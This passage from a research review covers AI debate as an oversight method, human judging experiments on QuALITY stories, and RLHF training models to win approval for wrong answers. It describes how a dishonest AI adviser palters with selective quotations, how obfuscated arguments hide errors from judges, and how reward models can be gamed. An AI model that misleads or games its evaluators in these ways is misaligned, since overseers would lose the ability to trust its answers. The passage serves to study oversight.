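Danry and colleagues cite Langer's copier study as showing that any explanation, even a poor one, influences behaviour. The figures for large favours contradict that. Their own experiment also can't show how much the explanations contributed, because every participant who received a verdict also received a reason for it. A fact-checker that simply said "false" might have moved people nearly as far. (The same group returned to the subject with a larger experiment in 2025.)

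Two slightly later studies did include people who saw only the AI's answer, and they reached different results. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) asked 80 people whether old Eurovision entries had finished first or last. Participants read the lyrics, heard 20 seconds of the song and made a choice. They then saw the prediction of a supposed AI that was right half the time. Half of the participants also saw a reason for the prediction, which ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

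These baseless explanations had no measurable effect. In both groups, people switched to the AI's answer in only about 8% of the cases where it disagreed with them. They don't seem to have seen through the explanations, however. Most of those who commented found them at least somewhat plausible, and nobody pointed out that some explanations praised the singer's delivery, although the AI had supposedly been given only the artist, country and lyrics. Participants mostly trusted their own ears, so they didn't need to notice the bad reasons to avoid being misled by them. But with only 40 people in each group and so few switches, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

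*Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues, 2024) used tasks on which people had much less basis for their own judgement. It asked 162 participants to predict from a few measurements whether a person was at high risk of a stroke, whether it would rain the next day, or whether water was safe to drink. The "AI" answered at random, and the researchers selected cases so that half of its answers were right. For one group, a program then searched real data for support. It looked up the most similar past cases and, if at least 60% of them matched the random answer, reported that percentage. Otherwise, it omitted the percentage and listed features that would have changed the prediction if they had been different. The figures were genuine, but the program selected them to make a guess look well founded, which is similar to paltering.

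When the AI disagreed with them, people who saw an explanation had about twice the odds of switching to its answer (odds ratio 2.18, 95% confidence interval 1.04 to 4.56). They also felt more confident in their final decisions. Initial confidence had a larger effect on switching. Among people who had no confidence in their first answer, about 87% switched with an explanation and 71% without one, compared with 14% and 10% of those who had felt confident. The analysis combines right and wrong AI predictions, so it doesn't show whether explanations made people worse at spotting errors. The confidence interval is also wide, and its lower end is close to 1, which would mean no effect.

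The contrast between these two studies suggests that explanations have more influence on people who know little about the subject. Sadeghi and colleagues argue similarly about the wider literature that an explanation persuades most when users can't easily judge the answer themselves. But the two experiments differed in many other ways, including the kind of explanation.

### When an explanation makes checking cheap

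In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed that people weigh the effort of checking AI advice against the benefit of being right. They questioned whether people accept bad advice because of a fixed weakness in how they think. In most earlier experiments, checking the explanation was about as much work as doing the task alone, so it made sense to skip it. If people do weigh effort this way, they should catch more errors when an explanation makes checking much easier.

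In one experiment, participants had to say which of a maze's four exits was the real one, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the answer was wrong, the route passed through a wall. The researchers measured how often participants failed to catch the AI's wrong answers.

In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted route made no clear difference in small or medium mazes. In large ones (50 by 50 squares), which take a long time to solve, it led people to accept fewer wrong answers. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not, presumably because following them was almost as much work as solving the maze. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct one earned 50 cents instead of one cent. In another version, the route turned blue after crossing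 a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw it.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) extended the idea to the whole field. Fok and Weld, who had both worked on the study by Bansal and colleagues, argued that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets people verify the AI's answer, and that it hardly matters whether the explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached that answer. For example, a large maze takes a long time to solve, but checking a proposed route takes only as long as following it. Highlighted words in a review don't make the AI's answer easier to check, because they show what influenced the AI but not whether it was right.

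Fok and Weld surveyed earlier experiments on 29 tasks to see whether people and AI together did better than either alone. They did in all five tasks where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. They did in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did as well when shown just the AI's answer and confidence. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations when the results were already known, and they acknowledge that verifiability is a matter of degree. A stricter test would classify the explanations before anyone ran the experiment.

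The maze results give only limited reason for optimism about detecting misleading arguments. The simulated AI always showed the wall it had crossed, whereas someone who wanted to mislead would try to hide the faulty step. Written arguments may also be more like the written directions, which didn't help, than like the highlighted route. Fok and Weld think most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. One exception they mention is a factual question answered with a passage from a trusted source, because the reader can check whether the passage contains the answer. But a passage chosen to mislead may leave out what the rest of the document says.

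## Debate proposed as a remedy, and its first tests on people, 2018–2022

A non-expert reading alone may never find the faulty step in a misleading argument. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed adding a second AI that is rewarded for pointing out that step. They wanted a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly, but the same method might also help people decide whether to believe a chatbot.

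### Judging one step instead of the whole argument

In their version of debate, two AIs each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Suppose a tenant asks whether she can end her lease in March. One AI answers yes, because the lease has a break clause. Its opponent replies that the clause applies only after the first year. The first AI insists that the year will be over by March, so its opponent quotes the start date on the front page, 1 June. The tenant can then count the months herself and see that March is too early, without reading the rest of the lease or knowing any housing law.

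Irving and colleagues' central assumption is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the example, the AI that answered yes could have kept arguing only by inventing a different start date, which the tenant could have checked. If the assumption holds, both AIs do best by telling the truth. Irving and colleagues say that whether it holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

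Debate must also handle arguments that are far too long for anyone to read. The arguer states what the first half of the argument establishes, and the opponent says which half contains the error. The arguer then divides that half in two, and the process repeats until only one step is left. An argument with a million steps needs about 20 rounds. Irving and colleagues proved that, in theory, a judge with very limited computing power could use debate to settle questions as hard as who would win a long board game if both sides played perfectly. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so they can always find the error, and that the judge makes no mistakes.

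The first experiment used a simple image-recognition program as the judge. Two AIs disagreed about which digit an image showed, and the judge saw only the six pixels they chose to reveal. It identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels and 88.9% after a debate. The debaters couldn't misreport a pixel, but the dishonest one could pick pixels that made a 5 look like an 8, a simple form of paltering (misleading someone with true information). The honest debater could usually counter this by revealing other pixels.

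Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photo showed a cat or a dog. They found it extremely difficult to lie successfully against someone who knew how to play, but the games were informal and they reported no figures. They also worried that judges might cling to what they already believed, or lose track of a debate full of unfamiliar concepts. In 2019 Irving and Amanda Askell called on social scientists to test debate on people.

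### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described debates between people about physics problems. The first judges, recruited online, often judged poorly. Barnes and Christiano then accepted only people who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the judges would be careful but unable to solve the problems themselves.

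Dishonest debaters avoided precise answers, made vague statements whose meaning they could settle later, or made only true claims that together suggested something false. To prevent this, Barnes and Christiano required debaters to set out their arguments as separate claims and let them question each other about what earlier claims had meant. These changes didn't help against what Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument, a long argument containing a few errors that neither side can locate.

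Someone can know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a very large number that isn't prime. Quick tests can establish this without revealing the number's factors. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that the number is prime can pick a smaller number and claim that the large one has no prime factors below it and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the large number, which would take far too much computation. Barnes and Christiano think a judge might see through this trick, but as far as they could tell, less obvious versions could be built for every physics problem they had studied.

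A debater picks a relevant-sounding claim that has about a 50% chance of being true even if the debater's answer is wrong, then argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer. If the answer is wrong, either the claim or the implication must be false, but nobody knows which. The debater then defends both of them in the same way. Each round doubles the number of steps and halves the chance that any particular step is the false one.

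After six or seven rounds, the argument has about 100 steps. Suppose it has exactly 100, the conclusion depends on all of them, and one is false. The honest debater knows from other evidence that the conclusion is wrong. But neither debater knows which step is false, so both give each step a 1% chance of being false.

An honest debater who knew where the error was could lead the judge to it in seven rounds of halving. Without that knowledge, the debater has to guess which half to attack in each round, and will reach the false step in only about one debate in 100. In the other 99, the judge checks a step, finds it correct and has no specific reason to reject the argument. The judge could check more steps, but checking ten at random gives only a 10% chance of finding the error, and a 95% chance requires checking 95.

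Suppose instead that all 100 steps are true and a dishonest critic claims there is an error somewhere. The judge again sees a long argument and a critic who can't say where it fails, and every step the judge checks is correct. A judge who trusts the argument unless the critic finds an error will accept the misleading argument, while one who trusts the critic will reject the sound one. In signal detection terms, the judge can trade misses for false alarms but can barely tell the two arguments apart.

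Long arguments also require near-certainty about each step. If a judge is 99% sure of each of 100 steps, and errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is 37%. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater. They thought this requirement was probably unreasonable.

Barnes and Christiano showed through examples that people can construct obfuscated arguments, but published no figures on how often judges accepted them. They also hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. They were less sure that obfuscation helped dishonest debaters in debates without a fixed structure, because those debaters had plenty of other tricks. Their work suggests that spot-checking a long AI answer can give false reassurance when the conclusion depends on every step.

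### Prover–estimator debate

One possible solution is to make the arguer write out the whole argument in steps that a person can judge, so that nothing is left to search for. But reasoning that is short for an AI may become far too long to write out this way, as the 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes what the opponent has to do. One AI, the prover, breaks its argument into a few claims. The other, the estimator, states how likely each claim is to be true, but doesn't have to find the error. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. It breaks that claim down further, and the process repeats until the debate reaches a question that a person can answer. The prover's reward depends on how far off the estimate was, and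 the prover loses points if it gets the direction wrong.

In the example with 100 steps, the estimator can say that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. Each step then has a 99% chance of being true, but the conclusion has no chance at all. To win, the prover has to find an estimate that is badly wrong. Whichever step it picks will almost certainly be true, which makes the estimate wrong by only one percentage point and earns the prover almost nothing. So the estimator can defeat the argument without knowing where the error is. (In practice, the prover would have to spread the steps over several rounds, because the estimator's computing costs grow exponentially with the number of claims in each round.)

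However, a dishonest estimator can give the same estimates for a sound argument with 100 steps. The honest prover can show that any step is true, but again gains only one percentage point. The method can't distinguish between the two arguments, so it rejects both, which avoids misses but causes false alarms.

An honest prover can therefore count on winning only with what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a stable argument, in which small errors in the individual claims have little effect on the conclusion. If each claim has at most a probability ε of being changed from its true value, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, where ρ is a small number. In the 100-step argument, a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be false, so ρ is 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective,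 when two-thirds of them did. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

The guarantee also requires that the honest prover can answer every question the argument raises, and that the final human judgment is correct. It covers average performance over many questions, so individual verdicts can still be wrong. A 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. The result is purely mathematical, so experiments still have to test whether people judge the final step reliably.

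### Debates about short stories

For controlled experiments on people, researchers used QuALITY, a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 texts, mostly science fiction stories (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). For each question, five people had 45 seconds each to skim or search the text and answer. The question counted as hard if most of them got it wrong, which happened with about half of the questions. When groups of three people had unlimited time, their majority answer was right on 93.5% of a sample of all questions and 89.1% of the hard ones.

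Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, reduced each question to the right answer and one tempting wrong one. Fourteen experienced writers took the place of AI debaters. They read the stories and wrote arguments of up to 500 characters, each with one to three quotations. When a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong.

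The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with the story for each question and another 30 seconds to settle on an answer. In some rounds they saw only the story. In others they also saw the quotations for both answers, or the quotations and the arguments. Parrish and colleagues report accuracy separately according to which earlier readers had found the wrong answer tempting:

| Wrong answer had tempted | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
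|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried readers | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

Quotations raised judges' accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points, and adding the arguments lowered it by 2 to 5 points. Parrish and colleagues conclude that the arguments had no clear effect. But the quotations were also part of the debate, because opposing writers had chosen them to support their answers. Judges evidently benefited from seeing the evidence each side had picked, but not from reading the writers' arguments about it.

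Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the result, since the median judge correctly answered 88.9% of the easy questions that Parrish and colleagues had mixed in to check attention. The exact time limit doesn't seem to explain it either, because pilot judges did about equally well with 60, 90 or 120 seconds. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey, 51 said they had used the arguments and 21 said they had ignored them, often after finding them misleading. Those who read the arguments were no more accurate than those who didn't. Judges also chose an answer about 1.2 percentage points more often for every ten extra words in its argument, even though arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long.

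Parrish and colleagues suggested that the arguments might have failed to help because the writers worked independently. Nobody took the second debater's role of pointing out the flaws in the misleading argument.

Later in 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested this explanation by adding counter-arguments, in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. One question asked what an alien ship was mainly concerned about, and the wrong answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending that answer quoted the ship's remarks about its "masters" and argued that these were probably bounty hunters. The counter-argument was that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

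This time the judges were 16 freelancers, the better-performing half of the 32 who took part in a pilot. They had up to five minutes for each judgment and could abstain. They judged each question once after the first arguments and again after the counter-arguments. For comparison, they also judged questions with only the story and quotations.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judgment, no arguments | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
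| First judgment, with arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| Second judgment, no arguments | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Second judgment, with counter-arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

The judges again did slightly worse with arguments, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 16 judges, the study could easily have missed a small effect in either direction. In these rounds, the payments made it worthwhile to answer if a judge was at least 60% sure. When Parrish and colleagues raised this threshold to 75%, judges abstained much more often, and about 13% to 14% of answers were wrong with or without arguments.

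Poor writing is an unlikely explanation. Parrish and colleagues rated a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments, which averaged above 7 out of 10 for both right and wrong answers. About nine in ten counter-arguments also responded directly to the opposing argument. The researchers suspect that the questions were part of the problem. When a question was about a fact in the story, the writer defending the wrong answer was at a strong disadvantage. But other questions asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, so both answers could be partly right and no single fact could settle the debate.

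The judges could also search the story themselves, and were right about three-quarters of the time without seeing arguments, so debate had less room to help. Julian Michael, Akbir Khan and their colleagues later ran experiments in which judges couldn't read the text. It is less clear that more turns would have helped. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), AI judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates. But even two turns are far fewer than the original proposal envisaged, in which the debaters continue until they disagree about a single claim that the judge can check.

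## Two opposed experts against one adviser, 2023–2024

In the earliest debate experiments, judges could search the story themselves, and the arguments didn't help them. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) withheld the story, so judges saw only what the debaters wrote and the passages they quoted. These judges did better with two opposed experts than with one adviser who might be lying.

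### Experts who had read the story

The 19 participants served as both experts and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with years of training in Jewish legal argument. The questions came from the hard part of QuALITY, again with one right answer and one tempting wrong one. The stories were science fiction, so general knowledge helped little. In 91% of debates, judges' initial confidence in either answer was between 45% and 55%.

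In a debate, each expert first wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's. The judge then estimated how likely each answer was, asked questions or made demands, and decided whether to stop or continue for another round. Each expert could write 750 characters per round, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The website highlighted word-for-word quotations in yellow, so the judge knew they were genuine, but a dishonest expert could still quote selectively or misinterpret a passage. By the end of an average debate, the judge had seen only 3.5% of the story.

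Michael and colleagues compared this with a procedure called consultancy, in which the judge still chose between two answers but talked to only one expert. The researchers randomly assigned this adviser to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The adviser could write and quote twice as much per round as a debater, so both procedures had the same total text limit per round. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which a model might learn to defend whatever its human raters will accept.

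Some experts were people and some were GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The judges were always people.

| | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, human experts | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Consultancy, human adviser | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| Debate, GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| Consultancy, GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

When the experts were human, judges were ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and debates took fewer rounds. Michael and colleagues estimate that even a perfect judge would have scored only about 92.5%, because some questions were arguable or had faulty answers. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate and consultancy did not differ significantly.

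The ten-point lead is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 21 points. It remained barely significant when the researchers allowed for differences between judges. They also added consultancy several months after they began collecting debates, and the group of participants had changed by then. The experiment is encouraging but not conclusive on its own.

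### The price of another round

If a debate went on long enough, the experts would eventually reveal the whole story, and the judge would no longer depend on them. Michael and colleagues therefore charged judges for each extra round. A judge's score was

score = log₂(p) − 0.05 × t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds. A judge who was certain and right would score 0 before the charge, one who said 50% would score −1, and one who gave the right answer only a 10% chance would score −3.3. Under this rule, judges get the best average score by reporting what they really believe.

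A well-calibrated judge who is 60% confident can expect to score 0.6 × log₂(0.6) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4), or about −0.97. At 90% confidence, the expected score is 0.9 × log₂(0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1), or about −0.47. Moving from 60% to 90% therefore raises the expected score by 0.50, which equals the penalty for ten extra rounds. Even a judge who is 90% confident should take another round if it is likely to raise that confidence to 92%.

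In 25% of the debates they got wrong, judges had decided after a single round, before either expert could answer the other. In another 8%, they switched sides and immediately ended the debate, so neither expert could challenge their new reasoning. Judges' scores affected their place on a leaderboard but not their hourly wage. Michael and colleagues suspect that judges were avoiding the time and effort of another round, which the researchers hadn't accounted for. This fits the maze experiments, in which people also seemed to weigh effort against reward.

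The judges' average scores were less impressive than their accuracies. Only judges of human debates averaged better than −1, the score for answering 50% at the start and leaving. A judge who was right 74% of the time and always reported 74% confidence would have scored −0.83 before any penalty for rounds. Judges of human advisers averaged −1.24, partly because of that penalty and partly because they were too confident in some wrong answers. Judges of human debates were better calibrated, but when they were at least 95% confident, they were right only 88% of the time.

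### Why judges chose the wrong answer

Michael and colleagues read the transcript of every human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict and noted what went wrong. These were the main causes, and a mistake could have more than one.

| Cause | Share of debate errors | Share of consultancy errors |
|---|---|---|
| Honest expert failed to use important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument by the honest expert | 38% | 20% |
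| Dishonest expert played to the judge's false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Judge relied on superficial behaviour | 13% | 8% |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% | 8% |
| Judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser | – | 52% |

Each column had only about 25 wrong verdicts, so 8% is two cases. The researchers also knew the right answers when they assigned the causes, and a transcript may not show that good writing swayed a judge. Still, missing evidence seems to have caused many more of the wrong verdicts than style did.

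Greater expert skill should affect the two largest causes differently. It could help an honest debater find a decisive passage they would otherwise overlook, although a dishonest opponent would presumably improve too. It would only make an adviser who hides such a passage better at hiding it.

For example, judges in both procedures had to decide why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold weapons to some Cubans. The right answer was that he wanted to use them as scapegoats, and the wrong one was that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. An adviser assigned to the wrong answer quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that he favoured any disturbance near the United States. The judge was suspicious and asked what evidence a dishonest debater would use for the other answer. The adviser mentioned that the police had later arrested the Cubans, but called the case for the scapegoat answer a tough sell.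 After 11 rounds, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, remarking that evidence might be hidden.

In the story, Pashkov steals an invoice from the Cubans and leaves it in a stolen car. The adviser quoted the theft but not what Pashkov did with the invoice. In the debate on the same question, the opponent quoted the line about the car, and the judge reached 99% confidence in the right answer after three rounds. Michael and colleagues picked this example for its contrast, so it isn't typical. But the adviser's method is a clear case of paltering, because it misled the judge with genuine quotations by leaving out that line.

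### Honest and dishonest advisers

Dishonest human advisers fooled judges 40% of the time, so the hit rate was 60%. About half of the advisers were honest, so an overall accuracy of 74% implies an accuracy of about 88% with honest advisers, or a false alarm rate of about 12%. These rates give a d′ of about 1.4, compared with an average of 0.24 in studies of lie detection. People evidently detect lies much better when they can question an adviser at length and demand genuine quotations than when they watch a stranger talk. The judges leaned towards believing advisers, even though they knew that about half of them were lying.

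Debate may lead consultancy partly because two opposed arguments are easier to judge than a single one. Under the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, a judge with a d′ of 1.4 for single arguments would choose correctly between two opposed ones about 84% of the time, which is the accuracy Michael and colleagues found. The estimate is rough, but it means that hearing both sides could account for the whole lead, whether or not the experts exposed each other's errors. Researchers could test this by giving judges a separate case for each answer, from advisers who never respond to each other. *Confirmation bias* mentions a later study of models trained to debate that included this "double consultancy", which was the strongest alternative to debate in that study.

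The pattern reversed when the adviser was GPT-4. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one. They learned to ask it for a summary of the whole story, or about the other answer, and its replies often revealed that it was defending the wrong one. Judges couldn't confirm that GPT-4 was honest in the same way, because failing to catch a lie doesn't prove that there is none.

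GPT-4 was also a poor debater. It used about a third as much new quotation per round as the human experts did, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates was repeated, compared with 3% for the experts. Judges rated it much worse at responding to its opponent. Debate and consultancy showed no difference with GPT-4 because it was bad both at deceiving alone and at exposing an opponent's deception. That result isn't evidence that people are generally good at catching misleading AI arguments.

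### Debates between AI systems

The next experiment used stronger AI debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4, write 16 drafts of each argument. Another copy, which couldn't see the story, picked the draft it rated most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument, while a lone adviser had up to 300. A program checked every quotation against the story and marked whether it matched. Julian Michael later told Quanta Magazine that the group had made the models good enough at debating to start getting results.

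Khan and colleagues recruited 30 fluent English speakers with good general reasoning skills, at $35 an hour. The recruits spent a week practising on easier questions and saw the right answer after each one. After a second week, the researchers kept 21 of them, based on how well they explained their verdicts and how often they agreed with the others. They didn't select for accuracy, because the method is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. The 21 judges also trained in calibration for an hour or two. They then gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions without learning whether they were right.

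Judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. On a separate set of 24 questions, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, so the wording alone gave some clue to the right answer. Khan and colleagues expected readers with the full story and no time limit to score at least 89%, so debate brought judges close to the level expected of those readers.

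Judges either read a finished transcript or could question the experts between rounds. In debates, they were equally accurate either way, which surprised the researchers. Studies of lie detection had also found that talking to a speaker doesn't help by itself. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in both versions, but the evidence was much stronger for finished transcripts (p = 0.001) than for live questions (p = 0.048).

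The errors resembled those in the earlier experiment. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. In 74% of the consultancies they got wrong, they had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. If half of the advisers were dishonest, the dishonest ones must have fooled the judges at least a third of the time. Khan and colleagues point out that an honest adviser can't produce evidence for the other answer because there isn't any, and a dishonest one claims the same thing, so the judge can't easily tell them apart. In 14% of the consultancy errors, judges had gone along with an adviser who offered no plausible evidence.

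The judges were better than the earlier group at knowing when they might be wrong. In debates with finished transcripts, they gave 65% of their answers with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those answers were right. Overall accuracy was 88%, which implies that about 77% of the less confident answers were right. Someone using debate could therefore accept the confident verdicts and check the rest further, though whether this works depends on the kind of debate. In the deliberately manipulated debates of *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

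Khan and colleagues also pooled several judges' answers to the same question, giving more weight to confident ones, which raised accuracy in debates to between 95% and 98%. Each judge had seen a different debate on the question, so pooling may have corrected for errors by careless judges, weak debates or both.

### Why persuasive debaters helped and persuasive advisers didn't

Khan and colleagues tested, mainly with AI judges, whether more persuasive AI systems are more misleading. They built 20 debaters of varying skill from four language models, having some choose the best of up to 32 drafts and others revise their drafts after criticism. This process relied only on the approval of a model standing in for the judge, not on the right answers. The AI judge chose the right answer more often as the debaters became more persuasive, but less often as a lone adviser did.

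The result for advisers follows from how consultancy works. The judge is right when accepting an honest adviser or rejecting a dishonest one, and the two are equally common, so

accuracy = ½ + ½ × (acceptance of honest advisers − acceptance of dishonest advisers)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all advisers are honest and a judge accepts 85% of the honest ones and 35% of the dishonest ones. The judge's accuracy is 75%. If advisers become more persuasive and the rates rise to 95% and 65%, accuracy falls to 65%. If the judge accepted every adviser, it would be 50%. Dishonest advisers have more room to improve because the judge already believes most honest ones, particularly since models trained with RLHF start out poor at arguing for false answers.

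A debate judge can't accept both sides, so accuracy is the share of debates that the honest side wins, and it depends only on how much more persuasive that side is. Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. An honest debater rated 100 points above its opponent would win 64% of debates, and one rated 200 points above would win 76%. The honest side's advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive overall, probably because a story contains more good evidence for the right answer than for the wrong one. Getting better at finding and using evidence therefore helps a debater more when it is defending the truth, and makes it easier to answer a misleading quotation. Stronger debaters did use more and longer genuine quotations.

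Another test with AI judges supports this emphasis on evidence. The judges did best when the experts could only quote, worse when they could quote and argue, and worst when they could only argue. Parrish and colleagues had seen a hint of the same pattern in people. Persuasive writing may therefore help mainly by drawing the judge's attention to the right passages.

The evidence that more persuasive debaters help human judges is much weaker. Khan and colleagues collected 519 human verdicts on debates and consultancies by two less persuasive models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. In debates, these judges were less accurate than judges who read GPT-4-Turbo's debates, as the theory predicts. But the questions were different and the two models were less capable overall, so persuasiveness may not explain the gap. People also did about equally well with the two models, although the AI judges had found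 Claude 2.1 far more persuasive, which suggests that AI judges and people aren't always persuaded by the same things.

### Limits of the two experiments

Both experiments depended on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and a judge who couldn't read the original couldn't tell. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey, 81% said they had relied mostly on quotations. Someone reading a chatbot's answer has to check its quotations personally, and many questions can't be settled by a single text. Other subjects would need other kinds of evidence that a judge can trust, such as the output of a program or the result of an experiment.

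The judges were also unusually well prepared. Those in the first experiment were mostly experienced debaters who had played the dishonest adviser themselves, and they met regularly to discuss their mistakes. They advised each other, for example, to ask for the text around a quotation and not to trust an adviser just for being responsive. Skill seems to have mattered more than it does in lie detection, since the two best judges were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged, though picking out the best performers afterwards exaggerates such differences. Khan's judges had weeks of paid practice. These accuracies therefore show what careful, prepared people can do, and an ordinary reader would probably do worse.

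Consultancy also differs from ordinary chatbot use. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that forcing an adviser to defend an answer it wouldn't choose can make consultancy artificially weak, which makes debate look better by comparison. A real chatbot usually gives the answer it rates most likely, and is right more than half of the time. But its users haven't been told to expect a lie in half their conversations, so they may question its mistakes less persistently than these judges questioned their advisers.

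The most important limitation of these experiments is that the experts had more information than the judges but did not reason any better. Anyone can understand the line about the invoice once they see it, but a patient who reads the decisive sentence of a medical paper may still not understand why it is decisive. Michael and colleagues saw little sign of obfuscated arguments, which are long chains of reasoning with an error that nobody can find, but questions about short stories seldom require such chains.

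Khan and colleagues had tried debate without hidden information, again with AI judges. When the judge and debaters were the same model, the judge was less accurate after a debate than when it answered alone on nearly all of ten standard tests. Claude 2, a weaker judge, was no more accurate after hearing GPT-4 debate. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, the debaters seemed to know too little to make a persuasive case. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), a larger study with AI judges, found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy across nine tasks. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate helped little or not at all compared with answering alone.

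The proposal's original purpose was to train models by rewarding them for winning debates, but neither experiment did this. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model this way on mathematics problems. It found that a critic kept the model from learning to fool a weaker AI judge, as long as the researchers limited the length of the critic's responses so that the critic didn't learn to fool the judge instead.

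## Evaluators checking answers from models trained on human approval

In the debate and consultancy experiments, researchers told the experts which answers to defend. Chatbots normally choose their own answers, and developers have trained most of them to give answers that people approve of. If people overlook certain kinds of error, that training could make those errors more common.

### Correct answers and approved answers

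In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people first rate a language model's answers or choose the better of two. Developers use these judgments to train a second program, the reward model, to predict how people would rate a new answer, because asking a person about every answer would cost too much. The language model then answers many questions, and training adjusts it to make answers with high predicted ratings more likely.

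Wen and colleagues distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether people approve of it, and how highly the reward model scores it. Developers care about correctness but train on the scores. Sometimes a language model exploits a quirk of the scoring that no person shares. For example, one summarising program learned to score well on an automatic measure by writing barely readable summaries. People can easily reject such output. It is harder for them to reject an answer that scores highly because the reward model has learned from human ratings to favour features that fool people.

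Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters approve 90% of right answers, 70% of wrong answers with a good argument and 40% of wrong answers with a clumsy one. A model does best by giving the right answer if it can work it out, but otherwise it can still gain 30 percentage points of approval by giving a good argument for a wrong answer instead of a clumsy one. RLHF should therefore be most likely to teach persuasion on questions that are too hard for the model and that raters can't easily check.

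### Evaluators before and after training

Wen and colleagues tested this with two small language models with about 7 billion parameters each. One answered two-choice questions about QuALITY passages and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs for problems from APPS, a benchmark that checks each program with an average of 34 tests. For each task, people judged answers from before and after RLHF to 250 questions, without knowing which version of the model had produced them.

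The 35 reading evaluators were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. The ten programming evaluators studied computer science or electronic engineering. They had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Wen and colleagues had dropped another 20 recruits after a trial round for reasons such as blind agreement, carelessness or cheating, so the remaining evaluators were probably better than average.

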